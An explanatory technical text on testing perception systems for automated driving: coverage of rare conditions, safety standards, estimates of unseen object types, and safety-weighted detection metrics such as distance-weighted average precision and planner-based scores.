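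A test set that covers every pair of conditions can still leave out a dangerous combination of three. The four recordings below contain every pair of values for three yes-or-no attributes.

| Recording | Night | Rain | Dark clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no |
| 2 | yes | yes | no |
| 3 | yes | no | yes |
| 4 | no | yes | yes |

No recording in the test set shows a person in dark clothing on a rainy night, so a detector that fails only when all three conditions occur together would pass the test. Testing every combination of three conditions would reveal this failure, but could still miss one that also requires the person to be half hidden behind a van. With one recording for each of the 15,000 three-way combinations, the test set would contain at most 0.15% of the possible combinations of all the conditions.

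Covering a pair also gives testers very little evidence about its miss rate. To show that the detector misses fewer than 1 in 10,000 people in one combination of light and weather, a tester needs about 30,000 encounters without a miss. All 25 combinations would take 750,000 encounters, and the 125 combinations of light, weather and clothing would take 3.7 million. In practice, testers will have strong evidence for a few combinations and only a handful of examples for most of the others, so they should report the number of encounters beside each miss rate.

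### What ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 ask of test data

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even though nothing in the car is broken, such as when a detector works as built but doesn't recognise a person lying down. The standard uses the term "triggering condition" for whatever sets off such a weakness. Developers have to test the known hazardous scenarios and then look for unknown ones. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* explains that they must also show that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable, and keep monitoring cars in service for new scenarios. ISO 21448 also requires data that approximate the real world well, but Sahu and Carlan point out that it gives no practical guidance on collecting them.

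ISO/PAS 8800, a newer specification for AI in road vehicles, goes into more detail on data. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, it treats a dataset much like software, in that developers write requirements for it, design it, build it, check it against the requirements and maintain it. The requirements come from the AI system's safety requirements, the operational design domain, and a list of properties including completeness, representativeness, independence and traceability. A dataset without night recordings is incomplete if the car will drive at night. Independence rules out the kinds of leakage described earlier.

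Completeness and representativeness conflict. A representative test set includes each condition as often as it occurs on the road, so it has very few examples of rare conditions. A complete set needs extra examples of them, which distort the overall score. Suppose 10% of encounters with people on the road happen at night, but half of those in the test set do. If the detector misses 1% of people by day and 5% at night, its miss rate on the test set is 3%. Weighted by how often each condition occurs on the road, the rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 5% = 1.4%. The tester therefore has to estimate those frequencies from ordinary driving.

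No list will contain every triggering condition. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* argues that an operational design domain can only be a coarse description, because the possible details of a single junction are practically endless. In the University of York's *Data suitability* (2021), Bosch engineer Lydia Gauerhof gives the example of a detector that may do badly on pedestrians in shorts because its training data contain too few of them. The clothing values in the table above would not reveal this weakness.

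Testers can add to the list by examining failures. In *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023), experts looked for causes in 62 scenes that statistical tests had flagged for suspicious misses. They identified possible new triggering conditions in 33, including cars loaded on a trailer. They found no explanation for the other 29, though there may be one.

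### SMIRK as a worked case

Companies rarely publish their data requirements, but *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for the machine-learning component of SMIRK, a demonstration system that brakes for pedestrians in a simulator. SMIRK's radar detects an object on a collision course, and a YOLOv5 camera detector then classifies it as a pedestrian or not.

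They chose a very small operational design domain: a simple country road in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian. The detector may miss no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. From this and similar requirements, they derived 20 requirements for the data, in four groups.

| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Relevant | Every image shows a road from the position of the car's camera |
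| Complete | The images include pedestrians at every distance from 10 to 100 metres |
| Balanced | The mix of people is fair with respect to gender and age |
| Accurate | No box is more than 10% larger than the pedestrian requires |

A table links each data requirement to the safety requirements it supports. If somebody later raises the top speed, an assessor can look up which data may no longer be adequate.

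Borg and colleagues then generated recordings for every combination of their attributes. In 560 scenarios, pedestrians cross from either side at four speeds, seven angles and ten distances. In another 56, they walk or run along the road. Repeating these 616 scenarios with each of eight simulated people gives 4,928. Covering every combination is feasible here only because the domain is small. Adding five kinds of weather and five kinds of light would increase the total to 123,200.

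The published scenarios also show how test data can fall short of a requirement. The data must include pedestrians at speeds from 0 to 15 km/h, and Borg and colleagues note that some detection systems have trouble with people standing on the road. But the scenarios only use speeds of 1, 2, 3 and 4 metres per second, so no pedestrian stands still. They also exclude people sitting or lying on the road, although a real car would have to brake for them.

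Each simulated person appears in only one set, to keep the sets independent. Three adults appear in the development data, two in the internal test and three people in the final test, including the only child and the only road worker. This split is sensible because it tests the detector on people it has not seen. But the 1,848 scenarios in the final test show only three people, so they provide good evidence about angles and distances but hardly any about differences in appearance. A real test set can have the same weakness if its wheelchair examples all come from filming one volunteer 500 times.

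### Testing the riskiest frames first

SMIRK's developers could generate whatever data they needed, but a tester working with real recordings has to decide which ones to label and inspect first. *Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC* (Hüger, 2026) proposes choosing them by risk. Hüger used a language model to suggest risky conditions for pedestrian detection, then reduced the list to six that a program could tag: night, glare, blur, crowds, small or distant pedestrians, and pedestrians near vehicles, who may be partly hidden. Each condition has a weight, and a frame's risk score is the total weight of its tags.

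Hüger applied this to 1,000 frames from Zenseact Open, using a small detector, YOLOv8n. He compared three ways of choosing 200 frames to audit: at random, by a simple set of rules, and by highest risk score. A frame counted as a critical failure if the detector missed at least one pedestrian in it and its risk score was above zero.

| | Random | Simple rules | Highest risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frames with a critical failure | 34.0% | 35.0% | 98.5% |
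| Miss rate per pedestrian | 95.5% | 94.7% | 87.3% |
| Frames tagged as near vehicles | 15.0% | 12.0% | 61.0% |
| Frames tagged with glare | 0.5% | 1.5% | 0.0% |

Most of the increase from 34.0% to 98.5% comes from the definition of a critical failure. Of the 1,000 frames, 634 had a risk score of zero and could not count as critical failures, whatever the detector missed in them. Only 366 could count, so random selection would reach about 37% on average even if the detector missed something in every one of them. A random set of 200 frames should include about 73 that could count. Hüger's random set contained 68 critical failures, or about 93% of that number, compared with 98.5% in the risk-selected set.

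The miss rate per pedestrian was lower in the risk-selected set, so the people in it were, on average, slightly easier for the detector to find. This is probably because the tags for crowds, small pedestrians and pedestrians near vehicles come from a detector's output, so a frame can get them only if that detector reported somebody. If it misses everyone in a sharp daylight frame, the frame gets no tag and a score of zero. The method therefore tends to pass over the worst failures. Hüger acknowledges that the tags can share the tested detector's weaknesses, and attributes the higher recall partly to the selected frames in which that detector had reported someone.

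The selected frames were also more crowded. The 166 with small pedestrians contained 2,210 people, or about 13 each. If a detector finds only 12.7% of people and its misses are independent, it will miss at least one person in 98.4% of frames that contain just two. With such a weak detector, almost any frame with several people counts as a failure, so the study can't show how well the method would find the rare misses of a detector good enough for a car.

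Selection by total score can also leave out a whole condition. Glare had a weight of 0.11 and small pedestrians 0.15, so the 249 frames tagged with small pedestrians filled all 200 places before any frame with only glare could get one. Hüger suggests a minimum number of frames for each slice, which would solve this, and a random sample for comparison. A fairer comparison would also count every frame with a missed pedestrian, tagged or not, and take the tags from labels or another sensor.

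As part of the proposal, Hüger reports each result together with the slices that have too few examples to support it, a practice that is useful with any selection method. His 1,000 frames included two at night and three with glare, so he draws no conclusions about night or glare.

### Neuron coverage

Some researchers have tried to avoid lists of conditions by measuring coverage inside the network. In ordinary software, testers check which lines of code their tests have run. This helps little with a detector, because nearly every image runs through the same code. *DeepXplore* (2017) instead counts neurons, the small units that make up a network's layers. Its measure, neuron coverage, is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test image.

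*DeepXplore* presents neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that a test set activates above a chosen threshold, as a good measure of how thorough a test is. All 10,000 test images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, covered only 57.7% to 83.6% of the neurons in three networks, which suggested that even a large test set leaves much of a network unused. But *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs covered close to 100%, and reports finding further failures after coverage was complete. The two results are compatible because coverage depends on the network and the threshold, so a tester can also raise coverage by lowering the threshold.

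Later versions of neuron coverage are harder to satisfy. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes one that records the range of each neuron's output on the training data, divides it into k sections, and counts how many sections the test images reach. This version requires more varied images, but not necessarily more relevant ones. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) concludes that coverage has only a limited correlation with robustness.

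Cheng and colleagues argue, plausibly, that the connection is weak because nobody can specify what an individual neuron represents. For example, bicycles may activate neurons that respond to wheels, and diners seated outside a café may activate neurons that respond to sitting people. The test set can then cover both groups of neurons without including any wheelchair users. Neuron coverage may help testers find unusual images to inspect, but it cannot replace counting the people and conditions that matter on the road.

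### Estimating what the test set has not seen

A list can't include types of object that nobody has thought of, but the number of types seen only once gives some indication of how often a car will encounter new ones. Further driving will probably turn up more new types if many in the test set appear only once, such as a sofa, a llama and a fallen road sign, but should rarely do so if every type has appeared dozens of times.

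The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, turns this into a number. If n encounters include N₁ types that occur exactly once, the probability that the next encounter involves an unseen type is about

N₁ / n

To see why, we can remove one encounter at random and check whether its type still occurs among the others. It doesn't if the type occurred only once, and the chance of picking such an encounter is N₁ / n.

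Suppose a fleet records 10,000 encounters with objects on the road, and 60 types of object occur exactly once. The estimated share of encounters that involve unseen types is then 60 ÷ 10,000, or 0.6%. If another 20 types occur exactly twice, a standard approximation gives a 95% range of about 0.4% to 0.8%. If the limit is 1 miss in 10,000 encounters, unseen types alone would exceed it if the detector missed more than one in 60 of them. The tester has no examples of these types, so cannot show that the detector misses fewer.

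*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the estimate to types with too few examples and applies it to devices that process their own sensor data. By the same reasoning, types seen once or never account for about (N₁ + 2N₂) / n of future encounters, where N₂ is the number of types seen exactly twice. In the example, this is (60 + 40) ÷ 10,000, or 1%. This figure is more relevant for a tester who needs at least two examples of a type.

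*Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) considers how common a category could be and still be absent from the data. Under the zero-failure formula, a tester who has recorded 10,000 encounters without a particular type can be 95% confident that it makes up less than about 1 in 3,300 encounters. But this limit applies to each missing type separately, and a thousand missing types that each occur once in 100,000 encounters would together make up 1% of all encounters. The Good-Turing estimate is useful for this long tail of rare types because it covers all the missing types together.

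The estimate can be badly wrong if the tester counts frames instead of objects. One llama that stays in view for 40 labelled frames then counts as 40 examples of its type, and N₁ falls to almost zero. The same happens if the fleet passes the same abandoned sofa every morning. The formula requires independent encounters, so the tester should count each object once.

N₁ also depends on how finely the tester divides objects into types. If "animal" is a single type, a llama adds nothing to N₁ once the fleet has recorded a few dogs. If every breed is a separate type, N₁ could be several times larger. The tester should divide objects by what the detector might find difficult, but nobody knows exactly what that is. Labelling errors also affect N₁, because a mislabelled object can create a type that appears only once, and an object that neither people nor software labelled isn't counted.

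Finally, the encounters must be a fair sample of the driving to which the estimate will apply. If developers have moved the strangest recordings into the training set, unseen types will seem rarer than they are. The opposite happens if they have searched the archive for strange objects and added them to the test set. The tester should therefore calculate the estimate from a random sample of drives, taken before anyone sorts the recordings. Even then, the estimate applies only to the same places and period. For example, a fleet that collected its data before electric scooters became common could have had very few types seen only once, so its estimate would have been low even though it would later encounter scooters.

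## Choosing scores that reveal dangerous misses

Once the test recordings are labeled and cover the right conditions, a tester has to reduce thousands of matches and misses to a few numbers. Average precision, the usual choice, works well for comparing detectors in general, but a detector can score high on it and still miss the people its car is most likely to hit.

### Average precision step by step

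In the earlier example of a frame with four labelled pedestrians and five reported boxes, the tester sorts the boxes from most to least confident, then recalculates precision and recall after each one.

| Box | Result | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true positive | 1/1 = 100% | 25% |
| 2 | true positive | 2/2 = 100% | 50% |
| 3 | false positive | 2/3 = 67% | 50% |
| 4 | false positive | 2/4 = 50% | 50% |
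| 5 | true positive | 3/5 = 60% | 75% |

Average precision multiplies each rise in recall by the precision at that point and adds up the results. Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2022), in *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, write this as

AP = Σ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) Pₙ

where Rₙ and Pₙ are the recall and precision after step n. Here the sum is 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.65. The detector never found pedestrian C, so its score could not exceed 0.75. It would have reached 0.75 by giving box 5 more confidence than the two false positives, without finding anyone else.

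In nuScenes, Caesar and colleagues calculate average precision for ten classes at four distance limits and take the mean of the 40 results. For cars, the lidar detector PointPillars scores 53.0, 69.6, 74.1 and 76.9 at limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres, for an average of 68.4. Its mean over all classes (mAP) is 30.5.

The nuScenes detection score (NDS) combines mAP with the average errors in position, size, heading, speed and attributes (such as whether a pedestrian is sitting or standing) for the boxes that matched an object.

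NDS = [5 × mAP + Σ (1 − min(1, error))] ÷ 10

For PointPillars, the errors are 0.52 metres, 0.29, 0.50 radians, 0.32 metres per second and 0.37. Subtracting each error from 1 gives five terms that add up to 3.00, so the score is (5 × 0.305 + 3.00) ÷ 10, or 45.3%. A missed object lowers only the mAP half of the score, because it has no predicted box whose position or speed could be wrong.

### What the averages hide

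MonoDIS, a camera detector, has an mAP of 30.4, almost the same as PointPillars. But PointPillars scores 59.7 for pedestrians and 1.1 for bicycles, while MonoDIS scores 37.0 and 24.5. The 1.1 for bicycles is also misleading. When Caesar and colleagues counted only boxes on roads and pavements, a PointPillars detector's bicycle score rose from 1 to 30, probably because many of the bicycles elsewhere were parked and half hidden.

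A class average hides failures to detect rare groups within the class. As in the earlier example, missing every wheelchair user barely changes a detector's recall for pedestrians. It doesn't affect the nuScenes benchmark score at all, because Caesar and colleagues left out classes with fewer than 10,000 labels. Wheelchairs, pushchairs, ambulances, animals and debris therefore aren't scored, although a car must avoid all of them. A tester has to report the miss rate for each rare group separately, and score debris detection in a way that doesn't depend on a known class.

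Averages also don't account for where an object is. In a miss rate for all road users together, missing a parked car 60 metres away counts as much as missing a child in the self-driving car's path. Average precision groups the child only with other pedestrians, but most of them are on the pavement. Distant objects also outnumber near ones. *Revisiting 3D Object Detection From an Egocentric Perspective* (Deng, Qi and colleagues at Waymo, 2021) found that four detectors had similar average precision within 5 metres and differed mainly at 20 to 40 metres, so the overall ranking depended mostly on distant objects.

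### Weighting by distance and time to collision

The simplest correction gives near objects more weight. Deng and colleagues weight each object by its distance d from the car, so that recall becomes

Σ 1/dᵝ over the objects found ÷ Σ 1/dᵝ over all labelled objects

They weight precision in the same way and set β to 3, so a pedestrian at 5 metres counts 1,000 times as much as one at 50 metres.

Time to collision, unlike distance alone, distinguishes a car coming closer from one driving away. For an object straight ahead, it is the distance divided by the closing speed, so a stationary object 30 metres ahead of a car driving at 10 metres per second is 3 seconds away. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) traces this measure to work by Hayward in 1972.

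Ceccarelli and Montecchi add a third quantity, how close the car and the object would come if both kept their present speed and direction. Suppose the same car approaches a parked car 30 metres ahead and 4 metres to the side. There is also a child 30 metres ahead and 3 metres to the side, walking towards the lane at 1 metre per second. Both are about 30 metres away and will be closest in about 3 seconds. The parked car will then be 4 metres to the side, but the child will be directly in front of the moving car.

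They use the three quantities to weight precision and recall, then summarise both in a weighted average precision. When they ranked nine detectors on nuScenes this way, the best detector in several settings differed from the leader of the official ranking.

### Support distance error

Deng and colleagues also changed how a box matches an object. Their measure, support distance error, depends on the distance between the object's edge and two lines through the centre of the self-driving car. The lateral distance is the shortest distance from the object's edge to a line in the driving direction, and the longitudinal distance is the shortest distance to a line at right angles to it. The tester calculates both for the real object and for the reported box, and takes the larger error:

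SDE = max(|lateral error|, |longitudinal error|)

A box matches if its support distance error is below 20 centimetres. Suppose a detector places a 2.5-metre-wide parked truck 30 centimetres too far from the lane. The intersection over union is 2.2 ÷ 2.8, or 0.79, which passes the usual threshold of 0.7 for vehicles. But the support distance error is 30 centimetres, so the box fails. The planner would calculate that the car has 30 centimetres more room than it does. Deng and colleagues find an object's real edge by combining the lidar points from every frame in which it appears, so they need no extra labels.

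To compare the two measures, researchers enlarged the outline of the self-driving car by 80% and looked for objects that overlapped it. Intersection over union averaged 0.903 where the detector and the lidar points agreed on an overlap, and 0.904 where they disagreed. Support distance error separated the two groups, averaging 11.4 centimetres where they agreed and 16.2 centimetres where they disagreed. This separation is partly built in, because an overlap depends on where the edges are.

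The new score, with distance weighting, also changed the ranking of the detectors.

| Detector | Average precision with IoU | With support distance error and distance weighting |
|---|---|---|
| 5F-MVF++ | 86.3 | 87.4 |
| MVF++ | 81.4 | 83.4 |
| PV-RCNN | 79.7 | 80.8 |
| PointPillars | 72.0 | 81.7 |

PointPillars went from 7.7 points behind PV-RCNN to 0.9 ahead. Within 5 metres, it beat both PV-RCNN and MVF++ even without the weighting.

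### Scoring the change in the planned path

A tester can avoid choosing weights by measuring what an error does to the planner. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, run a planner twice, once with the labelled objects and once with the detected ones. The planner divides the road into squares of 30 centimetres and gives each a probability that the car will be there at a given moment, up to 4 seconds ahead. Their score, planning KL-divergence (PKL), adds up the differences between the two predictions over these moments:

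PKL = Σ over future moments of D(P ‖ Q), where D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P × ln(P ÷ Q)

P is the probability of a square given the labelled objects, and Q is its probability given the detected ones. A perfect detector scores zero, and higher scores are worse.

Suppose there were only two squares, one where the car stops and one where it drives on. With a child in the road, the planner gives them probabilities of 90% and 10%. If the detector misses the child and the probabilities change to 10% and 90%, the difference is 0.9 × ln 9 + 0.1 × ln(1/9), or 1.76. If it instead misses a distant parked car and the probabilities change to 88% and 12%, the difference is 0.002.

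Philion and colleagues trained their planner on 1.2 million vehicle paths from nuScenes. They then removed five vehicles at a time from the labelled objects. PKL rose more when the removed vehicles were near or fast, while NDS hardly changed. They also showed people pairs of short clips of the same scene with different detection errors, choosing pairs for which PKL and NDS disagreed about which errors were more dangerous. In 79% of 730 responses, people agreed with PKL. This shows that PKL matches common intuition, but it doesn't show that PKL predicts crashes, and some participants' comments suggested they had misunderstood the task.

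*The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (Guo, Caesar and colleagues, 2020) applied PKL to every entry in the nuScenes detection challenge. The rank correlation between PKL and mAP was 0.93 across all entries, but only 0.47 among those with an mAP above 45, so the choice of score matters most for the detectors developers would consider using.

PKL can also improve when detection gets worse. For the detector Megvii, mAP fell from 53 on all scenes to 37 at night, but PKL improved from 0.77 to 0.30. Guo and colleagues suggest that night scenes contain fewer objects, especially pedestrians, which makes planning easier. PKL is therefore a poor way to compare slices, since emptier roads can improve the score even where the detector performs worse.

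### Which scores predict driving performance

Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, tested the scores against driving performance in the CARLA simulator. They trained eight lidar detector designs and saved each at two stages of training, which gave 16 detectors. They ran each detector with the same planner on 36 routes of about 1.5 kilometres. The table shows how strongly each score correlated with the number of collisions and with CARLA's driving score, which combines progress along the route with penalties for collisions and traffic violations.

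| Score | Correlation with driving score | Correlation with collisions |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes detection score | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Average precision | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Average distance between planned paths | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Distance between the paths' end points | 0.70 | 0.65 |

Weighting average precision by inverse distance raised its correlation with collisions to 0.96 but lowered its correlation with the driving score. Schreier and colleagues attribute this to defensive driving, which avoids collisions but completes less of the route. They advise against relying on planner-based scores alone.

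With only 16 detectors, a correlation of 0.85 has a 95% range of roughly 0.6 to 0.95, so most of the differences in the table could be due to chance. Schreier and colleagues also measured distances between paths rather than PKL itself, but the two are related. *A Step Towards Efficient Evaluation of Complex Perception Tasks in Simulation* (2021) shows that, for a planner that always returns a single path, an approximation of PKL leads to a similar distance measure.

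Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report a similar comparison in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, for a score that penalises boxes for leaving part of an object uncovered or placing it too far away. The average of this score and NDS had a correlation of 0.93 with simulated collisions, compared with 0.81 for NDS alone and 0.70 for mAP. They designed the score themselves, so an independent repetition would be more convincing.

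These experiments show which scores correlate with general driving quality, but not which score would reveal a rare failure, because 54 kilometres of simulated driving per detector will rarely include an object that a car meets once in 5,000 kilometres.

### One planner, chosen weights and long gaps

Deng and colleagues object that a planner-based score may change with the planner or the way it was trained. Schreier and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own results, since they used one planner for all 16 detectors. A tester can respond by using the planner that will run in the car, and scoring the stored detections again whenever it changes. But the planner's faults then affect the score. If the planner ignores cyclists, its path is the same whether or not the detector finds them, so missing every cyclist doesn't worsen the score. Philion and colleagues don't propose PKL as the only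 score, and a tester should also measure an ordinary miss rate.

Distance and collision weights avoid this problem but depend on judgement. Changing β from 3 to 1, for example, makes the pedestrian at 5 metres count 10 times as much as the one at 50 metres instead of 1,000 times. Weighting all objects equally is also a judgement, and a less plausible one. Testers can report results for several weightings, or replace the weights with a limit based on physics. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025), for example, treats an object as critical if it is closer than the safe distance defined by Responsibility-Sensitive Safety.

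Predicting movement is harder to get right. A child standing still on the kerb 3 metres from the car's path is not on a collision course, so weighting by present speed and direction gives her about the same weight as a parked car, but she may step into the road a second later. It is safer to give people near the road a high weight whatever they are doing.

Heavy weighting also makes the test set effectively smaller. Suppose a test set has 1,000 pedestrians at 50 metres and ten at 5 metres. With β = 3, the ten near ones carry 91% of the total weight, and the estimate is only about as precise as one from 12 equally weighted pedestrians. Adding thousands of distant pedestrians would barely improve it.

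Like the per-frame miss rate, these scores don't show how long a miss lasts when testers calculate them frame by frame. Neither does the share of frames with at least one critical miss, which Hüger used. Salay and colleagues instead define dangerous patterns over a whole drive, such as missing an object within 20 metres in at least 30% of frames.

Caesar and colleagues measure the longest gap in the tracking of each object and average it over all objects. If the tracker never finds an object, its whole time in view counts as the gap. With the same tracking method, the average was 5.9 seconds for PointPillars and 3.4 seconds for MonoDIS, although their mAP is practically equal. At 50 km/h, a car travels 82 metres in 5.9 seconds and 47 metres in 3.4 seconds. A tester should also report how many objects had a gap too long for the car to brake, because a few people whom the detector never found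 may barely change the average.

### Choosing the confidence threshold

A detector in a car runs at one confidence threshold, and average precision may favour the wrong detector for that use. Suppose one detector finds three of four pedestrians with no false positives and never reports the fourth. Its average precision is 0.75. Another finds all four, but when its detections are sorted by confidence, there is a false positive between each pedestrian and the next. Its precision at the four pedestrians is 1, 2/3, 3/5 and 4/7, so its average precision is only 0.71, although it misses nobody at a low enough threshold.

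Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false positives, which can make the car brake unnecessarily. Sudden braking is dangerous if another car is close behind. Guo and colleagues measured the trade-off by changing the threshold for cars and calculating PKL (lower is better) each time.

| Threshold | Megvii | Noah | MonoDIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.35 | 2.02 | 4.23 |
| 0.3 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 1.78 |
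| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 2.05 |
| 0.7 | 1.23 | 0.82 | 3.94 |
| 0.9 | 2.61 | 3.60 | 5.73 |

Noah did best at a threshold of 0.5 and the other two detectors at 0.3, so developers can't copy a threshold from one detector to another. These values were close to those that maximise the F1 score, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), a common way to choose a threshold. But F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, even though hitting a pedestrian is far worse than braking for a shadow.

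If a confidence score is the true probability that an object exists, the threshold that minimises expected harm is

harm of a false alarm ÷ (harm of a false alarm + harm of a miss)

If a miss is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.01. Few developers could use a threshold that low for everything in view. At ten frames a second, a detector processes 36,000 frames an hour, so one false positive in the car's lane per 10,000 frames would cause 3.6 false alarms an hour.

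Developers can remove many false alarms by waiting until an object has appeared in several frames. Schreier and colleagues set the confidence threshold at 0.3 and passed an object to the planner only after tracking it for four consecutive frames. At ten frames a second, this delays the response by 0.3 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels about 4 metres. Waiting also doesn't remove false alarms that recur in every frame. Setting a lower threshold for objects in the car's path than for those beside the road would limit false alarms without the delay. Whichever method developers use, the tester should report the miss rate and false alarms per hour, both measured at the same settings.

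### Driving systems that output no objects

Some newer driving systems use a single network to turn sensor data into a path. A few, such as SparseDrive, also produce a list of objects, which a tester can score like any other detector's output. Others produce only a path, so the tester has no boxes to match and can't calculate a miss rate.

A planned path can be scored by its distance from the one a human driver took. This is a weak test, since two different paths can both be safe. Schreier and colleagues report that earlier studies in two simulators found little or no correlation between closeness to the human path and driving performance. A better test is whether the planned path would hit a labelled object. Liao and colleagues used collision rate to judge a version of SparseDrive trained with the heaviest penalties for errors in the near side of objects. Its collision rate was almost 30%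 lower than the original's.

A safe path doesn't show that the system registered everyone nearby, because the car may have passed a pedestrian safely by luck. Suppose that ignoring a pedestrian would lead to a collision in only 1 encounter out of 20. To show that the system ignores fewer than 1 in 10,000 pedestrians, a tester would need about 600,000 ordinary encounters without a collision, or 30,000 in which ignoring the pedestrian would have caused one.

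## Finding rare objects in recordings and scoring detectors on them

Cars almost never encounter some objects, such as a fallen ladder, a loose horse or a child dressed as a ghost. Engineers call these the long tail, meaning the many kinds of objects and situations that are individually rare but fairly common when taken together. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* describes risk as frequency multiplied by severity, so a rare object that could cause a death may matter as much as a common one that could cause a dent. A tester who samples ordinary driving will find very few of these rare objects and has to search the archive of recordings for more.

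### Rare classes, rare forms and unknown objects

A rare class has a name and labels but few examples. Wheelchair users, pushchairs and debris are rare classes in nuScenes, and a tester can find examples of them by searching the labels.

A rare form is an unusual member of a common class, such as a person lying down. It is labelled only "pedestrian", so searching the labels won't find it. Jiang, Najibi and colleagues studied this problem at Waymo, the robotaxi company, in *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining* (2022). Waymo's public dataset labels every vehicle as "vehicle". Their detector had an average precision of 89.5 for all vehicles together and 90.0 for those between 3 and 7 metres in size, which make up 96% of the total, but only 60.2 for larger ones.

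An unknown object, such as a mattress in the road, belongs to none of the detector's classes. If the training recordings contain one, it usually has no label, so training treats it as background and the detector may learn to ignore it. Whether an object is unknown depends on the class list. Animals are a rare class in the nuScenes labels, but they are unknown objects for a detector trained only on the ten benchmark classes.

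### What fifty examples can prove

The *data card nuScenes*, a web page that reproduces the dataset's statistics, lists 208,240 boxes for adults, 2,066 for children, 1,072 for pushchairs and 503 for wheelchair users. At two labelled frames per second, a wheelchair user who stays in view for ten seconds is labelled 20 times, so the 503 boxes could come from about 25 encounters. *X World* (2021), a paper on accessibility and self-driving cars, states that people with disabilities are entirely missing from large datasets. The nuScenes labels contradict this, but 25 encounters would hardly be enough for a test.

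Even 50 independent encounters leave a wide range of possible miss rates. If a detector misses five of 50 wheelchair users, the measured rate is 10%, and the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 3.3% to 21.8%. If it misses none, the upper bound on the true rate from the zero-failure formula is still 5.8%.

Comparing two detectors on 50 encounters is also difficult. Suppose the first detector misses five people, and the second misses the same five and five more. They disagree about five people, and the first is right each time. If the two were equally good, five disagreements would all favour the same detector one time in 16, so the result is weak evidence that the first is better, even though it missed half as many people.

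Recording rare road users on purpose produces labels quickly, but not necessarily many independent examples. *PMMA* (2026), a dataset from Montreal, has nine categories of pedestrian, including people with walkers and canes. It distinguishes between a person alone in a wheelchair, a person being pushed in one, and a person pushing an empty one, which helps a tester find out which arrangement causes misses. But the researchers used only three wheelchairs, two walkers and two canes, and recorded everything in three sessions on one day. The dataset can't show how a detector responds to a wheelchair design that wasn't recorded, however many frames are labelled.

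### Searching with words and example images

Researchers often look for rare situations in simulators instead of recordings. Shimanuki, Nascimento and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Edge with the State-of-the-Art Insights into Corner Case Identification*, reviewed 110 studies. Of these, 25 only identified rare situations, 30 only generated them and 32 did both. Even the 25 that only identified them usually searched in simulation. The review's search terms included "simulation" and "generator", which may partly explain why simulation was so common.

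A tester can search recordings with a model such as CLIP, which can compare images with text or with other images. The program ranks every recorded image by its similarity to a phrase such as "a person in a wheelchair", and people check the highest-ranked images. Searching with a photograph instead of a phrase helps when the object is hard to describe.

This search can easily miss small objects. Common versions of CLIP shrink each image to 224 by 224 pixels, so a pedestrian 40 pixels tall in a frame 900 pixels high would end up about ten pixels tall. Searching sections of the image instead of whole frames avoids most of this shrinking. Searching only the boxes that a detector reports takes less computation than covering every frame with overlapping sections, but it leaves out everyone the detector missed.

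The tester should also measure what fraction of relevant encounters the search finds. One way is to hide 50 known encounters with wheelchair users in the archive and count how many appear among the images that people check. If 30 do, the search probably misses about 40% of similar encounters. It may miss even more if the 50 known cases came from an earlier search with the same model.

### Searching by disagreement and by rareness

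Jiang and colleagues tested two methods that need no description of the object. Both start with a detector trained on a small labelled part of the data, then search the rest for objects that the detector handles poorly or that were rare in its training data.

The first method compares five detectors with the same design but different starting weights. For each object, it calculates the variance of their confidence scores, counting a miss as zero. If two detectors report an object with a confidence of 0.9 and three miss it, the mean is 0.36 and the variance is

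(2 × 0.54² + 3 × 0.36²) ÷ 5 = 0.19

The variance is zero if all five report the object with a confidence of 0.9. It is also zero if all five miss the object, so the search can't find the objects that most need testing.

Disagreement can mean that an object is rare or that it is hard to see. More examples can help with rare objects, but not much with a distant car that returns only a few lidar points. Jiang and colleagues therefore kept only objects that returned more than 200 lidar points and were less than 50 metres away. This filter makes sense for choosing training data but not for testing, because the car still has to avoid a half-hidden child who returns only 50 points.

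The second method measures rareness directly. For every box the detector reports, the program takes the numbers that the network has calculated for that region, called features, and reduces them to a shorter list x. A second model, a normalizing flow, learns how densely the features of all the objects are spread and estimates the density p(x) around each one. The rareness score is

r = −log p(x)

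so an object in an emptier region gets a higher score. The rarest objects in Waymo's dataset included oversized trucks and a motorcycle underneath a trailer, but also a few boxes with wrong labels.

Jiang and colleagues compared the methods by using each one to select 1,268 tracks, where a track is one object followed through a recording. They counted vehicles larger than 7 metres as a stand-in for rare objects.

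| Search method | Share of large vehicles among the chosen tracks |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 2.6% |
| Disagreement | 13.7% |
| Disagreement, without hard objects | 24.6% |
| Rareness score | 30.6% |
| Rareness score, without hard objects | 31.9% |

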